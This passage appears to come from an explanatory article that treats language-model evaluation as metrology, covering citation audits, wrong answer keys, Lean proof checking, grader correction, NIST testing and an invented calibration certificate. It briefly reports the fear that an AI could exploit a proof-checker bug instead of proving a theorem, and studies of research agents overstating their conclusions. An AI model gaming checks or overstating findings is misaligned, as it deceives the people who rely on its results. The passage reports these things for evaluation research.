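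A source can also support a weaker claim than the one the model makes. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined the main conclusions of reports by seven AI systems. One program collected evidence for each conclusion from the report's sources, and another searched the same sources for limits and counterevidence. A model then scored how well the conclusion matched all the evidence. On each of four sets of questions, every system materially overstated at least 22% of its conclusions. For Gemini Deep Research, the share ranged from 85% to 93%.

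An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. *Deep FinResearch Bench* includes a correct statement about the price of a takeover, with a link to a page that had never existed. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), ChatGPT's claims scored highest for factuality, averaging 3.47, when their own citations supported them. Claims supported only by uncited search results averaged nearly as high, at 3.33. Citation audits therefore measure whether a reader can check a claim, which is related to accuracy but not the same thing.

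Suppose 98% of a model's citations exist, 75% of those support the claim, and 95% of the supporting sources are right. About 70% of the claims would then be supported by a correct source. How far the chain continues depends on the source. A handbook's figure for ethanol may rest on measurements with stated uncertainties, so citing it connects the answer to an existing chain. A shopping site that copied the figure could pass every check on the link, the topic and the support, but readers couldn't trace the figure any further.

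### Answer keys

Developers score models against reference answers, which can themselves be wrong. In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, then had people check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. In 2024, Gema and colleagues re-examined 5,700 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions had an error, such as a wrong answer key, an unclear question or several right options. In virology, 57% of the questions they examined had an error.

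People who write test questions are more likely to get the answers wrong when the questions are hard. Specialists wrote Humanity's Last Exam to challenge the best models. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. A review by the exam's makers found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a similar group of subjects.

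Errors in the answer key can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose the key is wrong for 5% of the questions, and a model is right 95% of the time when it states 95% confidence. Only about 90% of those answers will match the key, so the model will seem overconfident by about 5 percentage points. A developer who then lowers its stated confidence to 90% will make it underconfident.

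Comparing two models on the same test doesn't remove the effect of errors in the answer key. In the balance example, the error in the mass standard affects every object equally, so it cancels when the laboratory compares two objects. But when the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses a point, and a model that gives the same wrong answer as the key gains one.

The nearest laboratory equivalent of an answer key is a certified reference material, such as the powdered iron ore that NIST sells in bottles. Its producer checks that the bottles are alike and that the material is stable in storage. The certificate gives the iron content with an uncertainty and a statement of traceability. In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 33406, which extends this approach to materials with qualitative properties, such as the species of a fish sample. The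 standard covers uniformity, stability and the uncertainty of the assigned property.

Few answer keys would meet such a standard. MMLU is far from uniform, since a virology question was almost nine times as likely to have an error as a question from the test as a whole. Stability is also a problem, because the right answer to a question about a country's prime minister changes, and a question that enters a model's training data no longer tests the same ability. Most keys also give a single answer with no stated uncertainty. A test's makers could ask several experts to answer each question independently and publish the result, for example "B, chosen by 9 of 10". This would show which questions deserve less weight, although it would not be the probability that B is right, because experts can share a mistake.

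### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a stricter kind of reference. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer generally does the checking because there are so many steps. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and Mathlib is its main library of established mathematics.

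On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already part of Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it before the proof existed, so nobody could have adapted it to fit the proof.
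2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported this. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, listed 175,187 modules, all without errors, and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.
3. The code proves the right statement. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof is exactly the one in Mathlib.
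4. The proof is valid. Lean's own checker accepted it, and so did several independent ones in different programming languages.

Using several proof checkers is like having several laboratories measure the same thing, since any one of them could be wrong. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found a number of bugs in Lean's checker and others. Some feared that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so unprompted. Breitner therefore wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. It was among the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

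Valid steps in a proof add no uncertainty, unlike the calibrations in the thermometer's chain. If the checkers are sound, a proof of 17 million lines is therefore as certain as a short one.

People must still check whether the formal statement expresses what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though nobody can prove it. A faulty version that was true and easy to prove would be more dangerous, because every checker would accept the proof.

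Some formal statements also cover less than readers might assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, 290 theorems came with code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper offers a proof of a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result.

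Checking a formal statement can take a lot of work. In another recent formal proof, of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Doubt about whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem is a form of definitional uncertainty, and a better proof checker can't reduce it. This doubt is very small for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had carefully examined its statement in Mathlib.

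A proof checker can't serve as a reference for most of what people ask, because facts such as the boiling point of ethanol don't follow from axioms. Even in mathematics, a chatbot's English explanation is separate from the formal proof, and someone still has to check that the two match.

### Calibrating an automated grader

People grade free-text answers too slowly for large tests, so developers often use another model to grade them. That model is an instrument with its own errors, and developers can calibrate it against human judgements. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes how to correct the tested model's score for the grader's errors.

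The correction uses two properties of the grader. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right answers that it marks as right. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong. If θ is the model's true accuracy, the expected share of answers that the grader marks as right is

p = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the corrected accuracy:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

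Suppose the grader marks 600 of 1,000 answers as right, so p is 0.60. In a separate set labelled by people, the grader accepted 90 of 100 right answers and rejected 70 of 100 wrong ones, so q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. The corrected accuracy is (0.60 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.50, which is lower than 0.60 because the grader wrongly accepted more answers than it wrongly rejected.

The standard uncertainty, u, has to include the doubt about the grader as well as the doubt from the choice of test questions. With n test answers, m₀ labelled wrong answers and m₁ labelled right ones,

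u² = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

In the example, u is 5.2 percentage points, so an approximate 95% interval is 50% ± 10%. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, which includes small adjustments for limited samples, runs from 39% to 60%. A tester who ignored the grader's errors would have reported 60% ± 3%, an interval that doesn't contain the corrected value of 50%.

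Three quarters of the variance comes from the 200 human labels, so grading a million answers instead of 1,000 would only reduce the uncertainty from ±10 points to about ±9. The labels correspond to the calibration certificate in the thermometer's uncertainty budget.

We can also use these figures to estimate the chance that a single answer from this model is right, rather than the score for the whole test. Of every 1,000 answers, the grader accepts about 450 right ones and 150 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has a 75% chance of being right. A rejected answer still has a 12.5% chance.

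The correction remains valid if the share of right answers differs between the labelled set and the new test, but it assumes that the grader's two error rates stay the same. Suppose a new model writes more persuasive wrong answers, and the grader rejects 50% of them instead of 70%. If the model's true accuracy is 50%, the grader will mark 70% of its answers as right, and the old correction will give an accuracy of 67%. A developer should therefore label some answers from each new model.

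Published tests of graders are often small. *GANDR* (2026) describes a program that checks whether citations support claims in AI-written legal answers. Two annotators with legal training labelled 148 claims without seeing the program's verdicts. They found a problem in 80.2% of the claims it flagged, and it flagged 87.5% of the claims in which they found a problem. Its real detection rate may be lower, because the annotators saw only the claims that the program had extracted from the text.

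Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth, assuming that people agree or settle disagreements by a fixed rule. The traceability chain for a corrected score therefore ends with the labellers, and the interval does not account for any mistakes they made.

### Questions without an agreed answer

Many questions have no answer key because people disagree about the answer or nobody knows it yet. A critic could conclude that only answers someone could have looked up can be traced to a reference, and that these are the answers that need traceability least.

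Metrologists don't always have a natural reference either. Under the VIM, a reference can be a measurement procedure. To find the octane number of petrol, laboratories run it in a standard test engine and compare it with blends of two reference fuels, which are assigned the values 0 and 100 by convention. Rockwell hardness depends on how far a point of a specified shape sinks into a metal under specified loads. These values have no meaning apart from their procedures, but laboratories around the world can compare results because they all follow the same ones.

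A similar procedure could work for some model answers. Three dermatologists might examine the same photograph of a rash, use the same edition of a classification and settle disagreements by majority vote. A developer could then report how often a model's diagnosis matches the panel's. The panel's value as a reference depends on whether another panel would reach the same diagnoses. If two panels agree on 80% of the patients, a model that copied the first panel perfectly would match the second only 80% of the time. Drivers and engine makers can also check octane numbers by seeing whether fuels with higher numbers knock less. A panel's diagnoses need a comparable check, such as a biopsy or the patient's response to treatment.

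For questions that nobody has answered yet, a reference may become available later. A forecast has one once the outcome is known, and a conjecture has one once someone proves or disproves it. Until then, a developer can report only how the model did on similar earlier questions, and the reader has to judge how similar they are.

The reply is weakest when people disagree about values. If a user asks whether a tax is fair, a developer could poll 100 people by a published procedure and report that 70 of them think it is. The 70% would be traceable to the poll, but it would measure people's opinions of the tax rather than its fairness, which the user asked about.

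## Calibration certificates

The laboratory with the water bath never sees the national institute's standards, but it has a calibration certificate, a page or two long, that gives the thermometer's correction and the basis for it. Users of language models also depend on tests that somebody else carried out. Developers and public bodies publish many test results, but a user can't yet look up the reliability of a model's answers the way the laboratory looks up its correction.

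### What a certificate contains

The requirements come from ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, which NIST's *ISO\IEC 17025 Crosswalk* (2018) summarises clause by clause. For the bath thermometer, the main entries might be:

| Entry | Bath thermometer |
|---|---|
| Item | Digital thermometer, serial number 4127, undamaged |
| Method | Comparison with a working thermometer in a stirred bath |
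| Date and conditions | 3 March 2026, room at 21 °C |
| Result | Display showed 20.0 °C at 20.20 °C, so the correction is +0.20 °C |
| Uncertainty | ±0.06 °C (k = 2, about 95%) |
| Traceability | To the international temperature scale, through the national institute |

The certificate also names the laboratory, the customer and the person who authorised it, and states that the results relate only to the item measured. If the laboratory adjusted the thermometer, the certificate includes the readings from before and after the adjustment, when both are available. The owner can use the earlier readings to work out how far off past measurements were.

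ILAC (2020), the global association for laboratory accreditation, also requires the laboratory to give the expanded uncertainty to at most two significant digits, with its coverage factor and probability. The figure must include short-term effects during the calibration and effects of the customer's own instrument. It normally leaves out anything the laboratory can't know about, such as damage in transit. The owner therefore adds the effects of the display and the currents in the bath to the certificate's ±0.06 °C, which gives ±0.09 °C.

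Some certificates state that an instrument meets a specification. Suppose the specification for the thermometer allows errors of up to 0.25 °C. The measured error is 0.20 °C, but with an uncertainty of 0.06 °C the true error could be 0.26 °C. *Reporting calibration results* (2025), a guide from Britain's accreditation service, UKAS, says the laboratory has to take this uncertainty into account and describe its decision rule. If the rule requires the whole interval to lie within the limit, this thermometer doesn't pass.

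### Accreditation

Auditors sometimes ask that certificates list the reference standards the laboratory used. UKAS considers this unnecessary, because a list of equipment doesn't show that the staff are trained, the procedures are valid or the records are in order. Its assessors visit the laboratory to check these things. A certificate with the UKAS symbol counts as sufficient evidence of traceability, so the thermometer's owner doesn't have to examine the chain of calibrations.

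For each type of measurement, a laboratory's scope of accreditation gives the method, the range and the smallest uncertainty the laboratory can achieve in its normal work for customers. ILAC doesn't allow the laboratory to report a smaller uncertainty. Accreditation bodies also evaluate each other, so a certificate from one country can be accepted in another.

Evaluators of AI models have no equally established system. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Assessors could inspect an evaluator's records and training much as they do a laboratory's. Setting the smallest uncertainty an evaluator could credibly claim would be harder. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* describes a colleague who repeats an evaluation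 the next day and finds that the top two models have swapped places. The models are the same, but the prompt template, the random seed and the people scoring the answers differ slightly. Evaluators could measure how much their results vary by independently testing the same model, as laboratories do with the same sample.

### Drift and recalibration

A certificate describes the thermometer on the day of the test. Suppose the sensor then ages and its readings fall by 0.02 °C a year. After three years the correction should be +0.26 °C, so an owner who still adds 0.20 °C makes an error of 0.06 °C, equal to the certificate's expanded uncertainty. Kacker (2008), in *Why and When Should One Calibrate a Measurement System*, points out that a stated uncertainty stops being valid once the system goes out of calibration.

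ISO/IEC 17025 forbids laboratories to recommend a recalibration interval on a certificate unless the customer has agreed. According to its *Recommended Calibration Interval*, NIST generally neither requires nor recommends a set interval. The right interval depends on how the owner uses the instrument, how much it tends to drift, what uncertainty the work requires and how serious a mistake would be. Owners who want a longer interval need evidence that the instrument is stable, which NIST (2019) expects from the official weights and measures laboratories it recognises.

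Kacker suggests checking the system regularly instead of relying on a conventional recalibration interval. The owner of the bath thermometer could put it in melting ice once a month and send it for recalibration whenever the reading changes.

### Accuracy on the test and beyond it

A certificate for a model would need a result with an uncertainty. NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), explains how to calculate that uncertainty. It distinguishes two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions that could have been in the test.

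The difference affects the uncertainty. Suppose a tester asks n questions m times each. Let w be the variance within questions, which comes from the model's inconsistency on the same question, and b the variance between questions, as in the earlier comparison of two models with 80% accuracy. Then

u²(benchmark accuracy) = w / (n·m)

u²(generalized accuracy) = b / n + w / (n·m)

For a model with 80% accuracy, a w of 0.04, a b of 0.12 and a test of 1,000 questions, the expanded uncertainties (k = 2) are:

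| Times each question is asked | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Once | ±1.3 points | ±2.5 points |
| Ten times | ±0.4 points | ±2.2 points |

Repeating the same questions quickly produces a precise estimate of benchmark accuracy, but it hardly helps with generalized accuracy, which needs more questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a test when there is no good evidence that they would differ on other questions of the same kind. NIST found such pairs in its own data. Generalized accuracy is the figure needed to predict how a model will do on next week's questions, and it is useful for this only if the test questions are representative of them.

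The data came from 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, which consists of difficult science questions, BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual knowledge test. Keller and colleagues analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, a standard method in other fields. In a simple version, the probability p of a right answer depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

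log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The method assumes that question difficulties follow a bell-shaped distribution. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but it relies on more assumptions, some of which a tester can check. The estimated difficulties can also help identify faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, they were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels.

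The method also separates the variance within questions from the variance between them. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one made up of word problems about small tables and the other asking whether an argument is logically valid. When the models answered the same question repeatedly, they were more consistent on the table task than on the logic task, but their results varied more from one table question to another. Asking repeatedly and taking the majority answer would therefore help a user more with the logic questions, while for the tables it would be more useful to know which questions the model gets wrong.

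### Draft guidance and blind tests

In January 2026 NIST also released a draft of AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on testing language models with automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on 31 March, and NIST had apparently not published a final version by early December. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluators, still linked to the initial draft in its guide to good practice. That guide does not cover how to interpret results. A broader NIST framework for designing tests, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), was open for comments until 6 October.

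Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models tested as agents, which carry out tasks with tools. The same agent often succeeded in one run and failed in the next under identical conditions. The comment recommends making repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment also recommends reporting the severity of failures, because an average counts a wrongly formatted answer the same as a deleted database.

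NIST began a blind-test programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Developers can volunteer a model, and NIST tests it on data the developers have never seen. According to NIST (2026), the published results will give the dataset, task, model, metric, score and measures of uncertainty. These are among the entries on a calibration certificate, and they come from an organisation that doesn't sell the model.

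The programme is still small. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all using images rather than ordinary text questions: 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), 10,000 on human genetic variants and 3,000 on recognising public safety events. NIST launched the programme with results from one example model and planned to start evaluating others in August. Apparently, no further results had come out by early December.

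With 10,000 independent trials, the sampling uncertainty of an error rate is at most ±1 percentage point (k = 2). This precision applies only to the tested task. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting results to carry over to new data and tasks, and state that a published result is not an endorsement.

### Model cards and narrower tests

Most of what developers publish about reliability is in model cards and system cards. A model card describes a model's intended uses, training and test results, and a system card also covers the safeguards around it. These documents are often much longer than a calibration certificate. They are more like a manufacturer's data sheet, because the developer writes them about its own product and they cover many abilities instead of one defined use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine recent cards and reports, and none included results on probability calibration.

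A card for a general model also can't describe every product other companies build with it. An airline customer who wants to know how far to trust the airline's chatbot would need a test of that chatbot, run with its instructions and the airline's policies.

Saxon and colleagues call for a profession of model metrology to build tests of this kind. They compare AI researchers with the early microscope users who built their own instruments before specialists took over the job. They think the present incentives are wrong, because researchers gain from benchmarks that become popular and companies gain from tests that show their latest product to be the best. Model metrologists would instead build tests for a concrete task, with limits that experts in the field can describe. The tests would generate new cases each time, and customers could run them with their own models and rules.

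For the airline, a second model would play difficult customers, such as a stranded traveller or someone pushing for a discount. A program would check the chatbot's replies against the company's policy. New cases make it harder for a model to succeed by memorising answers. However, the program that generates them becomes part of the measuring equipment, so if it changes, this year's score may not be comparable with last year's.

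### A certificate with an expiry date

*Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, August 2026) contains the closest existing proposal to a calibration certificate for an AI system. It describes a signed, dated, machine-readable file that identifies the model, its version and the test data, and gives a score with an interval, the method and a date for recalibration.

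The worked example is a simulated AI agent that acts on someone's behalf. One program checks before each action whether the agent may take it, and another checks afterwards whether the action matched what was authorised. Both programs are logistic regressions, which are simple statistical classifiers, not language models. Each program gets marks between 0 and 1 for accuracy, robustness to noise added to its inputs, and explainability, which measures how much its predictions depend on the declared inputs. The geometric mean of these marks is 0.937 for the first program and 0.862 for the second. Their product is the certified score, 0.808, with a 95% interval from 0.768 to 0.847. The recalibration date is 90 days after issue.

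The interval accounts for all the marks coming from the same 300 test cases. If these happen to be unusually easy, several marks may be too high together. To measure this effect, Sokolov and colleagues drew 300 cases from the test set 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated all the marks from each draw. Treating the two programs' scores as independent of each other would have given an interval of 0.773 to 0.843, about 11% narrower. Ignoring the correlations among the three marks within a program makes the first program's own interval 15% too narrow and the second's about 13% too narrow.

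Using an interval that is too narrow can change a decision. Their rule allows an action if the whole interval is above a chosen threshold and sends it for further review if the threshold falls inside the interval. The action is allowed at a threshold of 0.75 and goes to review at 0.80. At 0.77, the narrower interval would wrongly allow an action that the correct interval sends for review.

They also simulated nine situations with a known true score. The 95% intervals that wrongly assumed the marks were independent contained the true score between 80.2% and 99.8% of the time, depending on the situation. These intervals were too narrow when the marks tended to rise and fall together and too wide when the marks tended to move in opposite directions. Intervals that included the correlations contained the true score between 94.1% and 97.1% of the time.

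Other choices mattered more than the independence assumption. In a related analysis of the same simulated system, Sokolov and colleagues changed the kind of disturbance in the robustness test, and every score rose by 1.1 to 3.4 times the width of its interval. Two honest testers could therefore certify the same system with intervals that don't overlap, so the certificate has to record the kind of disturbance, as Sokolov and colleagues recommend.

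The score itself is a bigger problem for someone deciding whether to trust an answer. It combines accuracy with two other qualities, so a score of 0.808 doesn't mean that 80.8% of answers are right. The 90 days also don't come from observed drift, since nothing in the simulation ages. The proposal shows how to build a machine-readable certificate, but the certificate would have to report how often answers are right before it could help someone judge an individual one.

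### A specimen for one kind of question

The specimen below does report frequencies. It covers a chatbot that gives the boiling points of solvents, and every detail is invented.

| Entry | SPECIMEN: invented product and results |
|---|---|
| Certificate | No. 0001, issued on 20 November 2026 by an outside test laboratory without accreditation |
| Item | "Solvent Helper": model M, version of 1 September 2026; system prompt no. 4; no web search |
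| Kind of question | Boiling point of one named solvent at 101.325 kPa, in English |
| Right answer | Within 1 °C of the value in handbook H |
| Method | Random sample of 1,000 such questions that users typed in October 2026; each asked five times in a new conversation |
| Date and conditions | 16 to 18 November 2026, through the public website |
| Result for all answers | 86% ± 2% right |
| Stated confidence of 90% or more | 70% of answers, of which 94% ± 2% right |
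| Stated confidence of 60% to 89% | 20% of answers, of which 76% ± 6% right |
| Stated confidence below 60% | 10% of answers, of which 50% ± 10% right |
| Basis of the ± figures | k = 2, about 95%; sampling only |
| Traceability | To handbook H; 1 of 100 values rechecked against published measurements was wrong |
| Not covered | Mixtures, other pressures, follow-up questions, solvents not in the handbook |
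| Validity | Until any change to the item; 200 control questions every week |
| Next full test | 18 February 2027, at the customer's request |

The ±2% for all answers is the uncertainty in generalized accuracy. With a variance of 0.09 between questions and 0.03 within them, the standard uncertainty is √(0.09/1000 + 0.03/5000), or about 1 percentage point. For the rows on stated confidence, the laboratory conservatively counted the five answers to each question as one.

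Sampling users' real questions makes the test representative of October's use, so the result already includes the effect of ordinary differences in phrasing. But the laboratory could use only questions with a value in the handbook, and the model may do worse on the rest.

### Changes after the test

Unlike a thermometer, which drifts gradually, a model with fixed parameters doesn't change with age. Its behaviour changes when someone replaces the model or alters the software around it, and the change can be large and immediate. A scheduled recalibration date gives no protection if the provider updates the model before then.

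In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 9 percentage points more often than Claude Opus 4.1 and had about half the Brier score. Although the newer version was better and had its own name, a certificate for the older one would still have been wrong about it. Greater accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the rest of a certificate still holds. The Princeton University group compared models released between early 2024 and late 2025 and found that consistency, robustness and predictability had improved much less than accuracy.

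The weekly control questions are meant to detect unannounced updates. Benchmark accuracy is the right measure here because the laboratory wants to know whether the model has changed, not how well it answers questions in general. If the laboratory asks the same 200 questions each week, a change of more than about 3.5 percentage points between weeks would be unlikely to arise by chance. With 200 new questions each week, the change would have to exceed about 7 points. A good result can't rule out that an update has made the model worse on questions the control set doesn't represent.

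Changes to prompts and tools can matter as much as a new model. The notes that Miao and Ungar added to their requests shifted stated confidence by more than 50 points, so a new system prompt could invalidate the specimen's rows on stated confidence even if the answers stayed the same. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, the share of GPT-5.4's claims that its citations supported fell by 62 points when they raised the limit on tool calls. Giving Solvent Helper web search might well improve its boiling points, but it would need a new certificate whether or not they improved.

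New kinds of question are harder to detect because the product hasn't changed. Suppose 30% of users start asking about mixtures, and the model gets 40% of those questions right. Overall accuracy falls from 86% to 72%, but accuracy on the control questions stays the same. Such gaps vary in size. In tests by Qin and Andriushchenko, most models' coverage was above 80% for small answers but below 65% for very large ones.

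The specimen certificate would still be accurate because it excludes mixtures, but the people asking about mixtures may never read it. In a related case, when a calibration doesn't cover all of an instrument's main functions, UKAS wants the words "Limited Calibration" on the instrument's label. Software could go further by checking whether the certificate covers a question and leaving out the percentage if it doesn't. That check would also make mistakes, and the laboratory would have to test it too.

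### Test questions in the training data

If a model has seen the test questions during training, the certificate is wrong from the first day. Suppose a share λ of the test questions leaked, the model answers all of those correctly, and its accuracy on the others is p. Its expected score is then

λ + (1 − λ)·p

If 20% of the questions leaked, a model with a real accuracy of 86% scores 89%, which is outside the specimen's ±2%. A model with a real accuracy of 40% scores 52%. The same leak therefore inflates scores more on hard tests, where developers most want to show progress. Repeating the questions doesn't reveal the leak, because a model that memorised the answers gives them every time.

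A tester can look for leaks by writing new questions of the same kind. Saxon and colleagues note that results on one benchmark usually predict results on similar ones so well that an exception can be a sign of leakage. A tester can also keep the test secret, as NIST does in its blind-test programme. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to make tests of proprietary models more trustworthy.

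For Solvent Helper, the laboratory used questions that users typed after the model's version date. The model may still have learned the handbook's values in training, but the product is meant to recall such values. This would be a problem only if the developer had trained the model specifically on the solvents in the test. The weekly control questions are more likely to end up in training data, because the laboratory sends them through the public website and the provider could save them. The laboratory should therefore replace some of them regularly and ask the old and new ones side by side for a few weeks.

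### What a certificate implies about one answer

Suppose a user asks Solvent Helper for the boiling point of a solvent, and it replies "111 °C" with a stated confidence of 95%. If the product hasn't changed and the question is typical of those in the test, the specimen supports a 94% chance that the answer is within 1 °C of the handbook value. The ±2% is the laboratory's uncertainty about the 94%, not the possible error in the temperature.

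A thermometer's calibration certificate supports a stronger conclusion about a single reading than a language model's test results do about a single answer. A laboratory can calibrate a thermometer at 20 °C and 30 °C and estimate the correction at 25 °C, because the sensor's error normally changes smoothly with temperature. Questions have no similar scale. A model may give the correct boiling point for one solvent and the wrong one for another with almost the same name, so its results on tested solvents don't determine its error on the next one.

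In the specimen, three quarters of the variance in results is between questions, so the model tends to be right nearly every time about some solvents and wrong nearly every time about others. For the user's solvent, the chance of a right answer may be close to 100% or close to zero. The figure of 94% is reasonable for someone who knows only the kind of question and the stated confidence. A chemist who knows that the solvent is obscure should expect a lower chance, but the certificate doesn't show how much lower unless the laboratory tested obscure solvents separately.

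A certificate is most useful for questions that the laboratory did not test. For each question it did test, the laboratory could publish how often the model was right, such as five times out of five, but it could just as easily publish the handbook value. For an untested question, Solvent Helper could print "111 °C; 94% of similar answers were right in November 2026" and link to the certificate, which would show which answers were counted as similar.

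## How readers use a reported uncertainty

Knowing that 94% of similar answers were right helps readers only if they can use the figure to make a decision. Engineers usually agree on how to do this before anyone takes a measurement. Most chatbot users have no such agreement, and in experiments they have been poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Decision rules and safety margins

Suppose a process works only if the water bath is no warmer than 20.25 °C. The laboratory's result of 20.20 °C ± 0.09 °C is below this limit, but the interval extends to 20.29 °C. If the uncertainty is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.045 °C, there is an 87% chance that the bath is cool enough.

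Whether 87% is enough depends on the laboratory's decision rule for taking uncertainty into account. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) describes several. Under simple acceptance, any value up to the limit passes, so 20.20 °C passes. Other rules subtract a safety margin, called a guard band, from the limit. If the guard band equals the expanded uncertainty, U, the highest accepted value is 20.16 °C, and 20.20 °C fails. This rule accepts a value only if its whole interval is within the limit.

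| Guard band | Highest accepted value | Greatest chance that an accepted bath is too warm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.250 °C | 50% |
| 0.83 U | 20.175 °C | 5% |
| U | 20.160 °C | 2.5% |
| 1.5 U | 20.115 °C | 0.16% |

The last column applies to a measured value exactly at the highest accepted one. Lower values carry less risk.

A guard band reduces the risk of wrongly accepting a bath but increases the risk of wrongly rejecting one. If many laboratories with equally good equipment measured a bath whose true temperature was 20.30 °C, 13% of them would wrongly accept it under simple acceptance, but only 0.1% would with a guard band of 0.09 °C. For a bath at 20.20 °C, the guard band would raise the share that wrongly reject it from 13% to 81%. As JCGM points out, moving the acceptance limit reduces one risk but increases the other, so only a better measurement can reduce both. With an expanded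 uncertainty of 0.04 °C, the highest accepted value would be 20.21 °C, and a result of 20.20 °C would pass.

Sometimes the margin belongs on the other side of the limit. In an example from JCGM, police enforce a limit of 100 km/h with a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2%. If they issue tickets only for measured speeds of 107 km/h or more, the probability that a ticketed driver was speeding is at least 99.9%.

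The same result can pass under one rule and fail under another, so ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before the measurement. The customer specifies the rule and bears the risk of a wrong decision. A rule can also have more than two outcomes. Under one that ILAC describes, 20.20 °C would be a "conditional pass".

### When an answer is worth using

A chatbot user rarely has a tolerance like 20.25 °C, but can derive a rule from what a mistake would cost. Let G be the gain from using a right answer, L the loss from using a wrong one and p the chance that the answer is right. The expected gain from using the answer is

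p · G − (1 − p) · L

If declining to use it costs nothing, the answer is worth using when

p > L / (G + L)

If a wrong answer costs nine times what a right one gains, the threshold is 9/10, or 90%.

For example, a chemist uses a boiling point from Solvent Helper, the invented chatbot from the specimen certificate, instead of looking it up. A right answer saves 10 minutes, and a wrong one ruins a distillation and wastes 90 minutes. Of the answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more, 94% were right, so using one saves 4 minutes on average. Of those with a stated confidence of 60% to 89%, 76% were right, so using one loses 14 minutes on average.

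The threshold depends on how much time the reader loses by declining an answer. If the handbook is in another building and fetching it takes 20 minutes longer, the threshold falls to 70%, and the second group of answers becomes worth using too.

A guard band can also be seen as a threshold set by how much worse one mistake is than the other. Requiring a 97.5% chance that the bath is cool enough makes sense if wrongly accepting a bath is 39 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. Simple acceptance suits someone who considers the two mistakes equally bad.

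The calculation requires a figure that matches actual frequencies. If only 75% of answers marked 90% are right, a user with a threshold just below 90% who relies on these answers loses, on average, 1.5 times the gain from a right answer each time. The user must also know how large the possible losses are, which is hard for a question about medication. People do seem to recognise that the stakes differ. Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), and 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health advice, compared with 42% for role-playing and entertainment.

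### Judging an answer by its text

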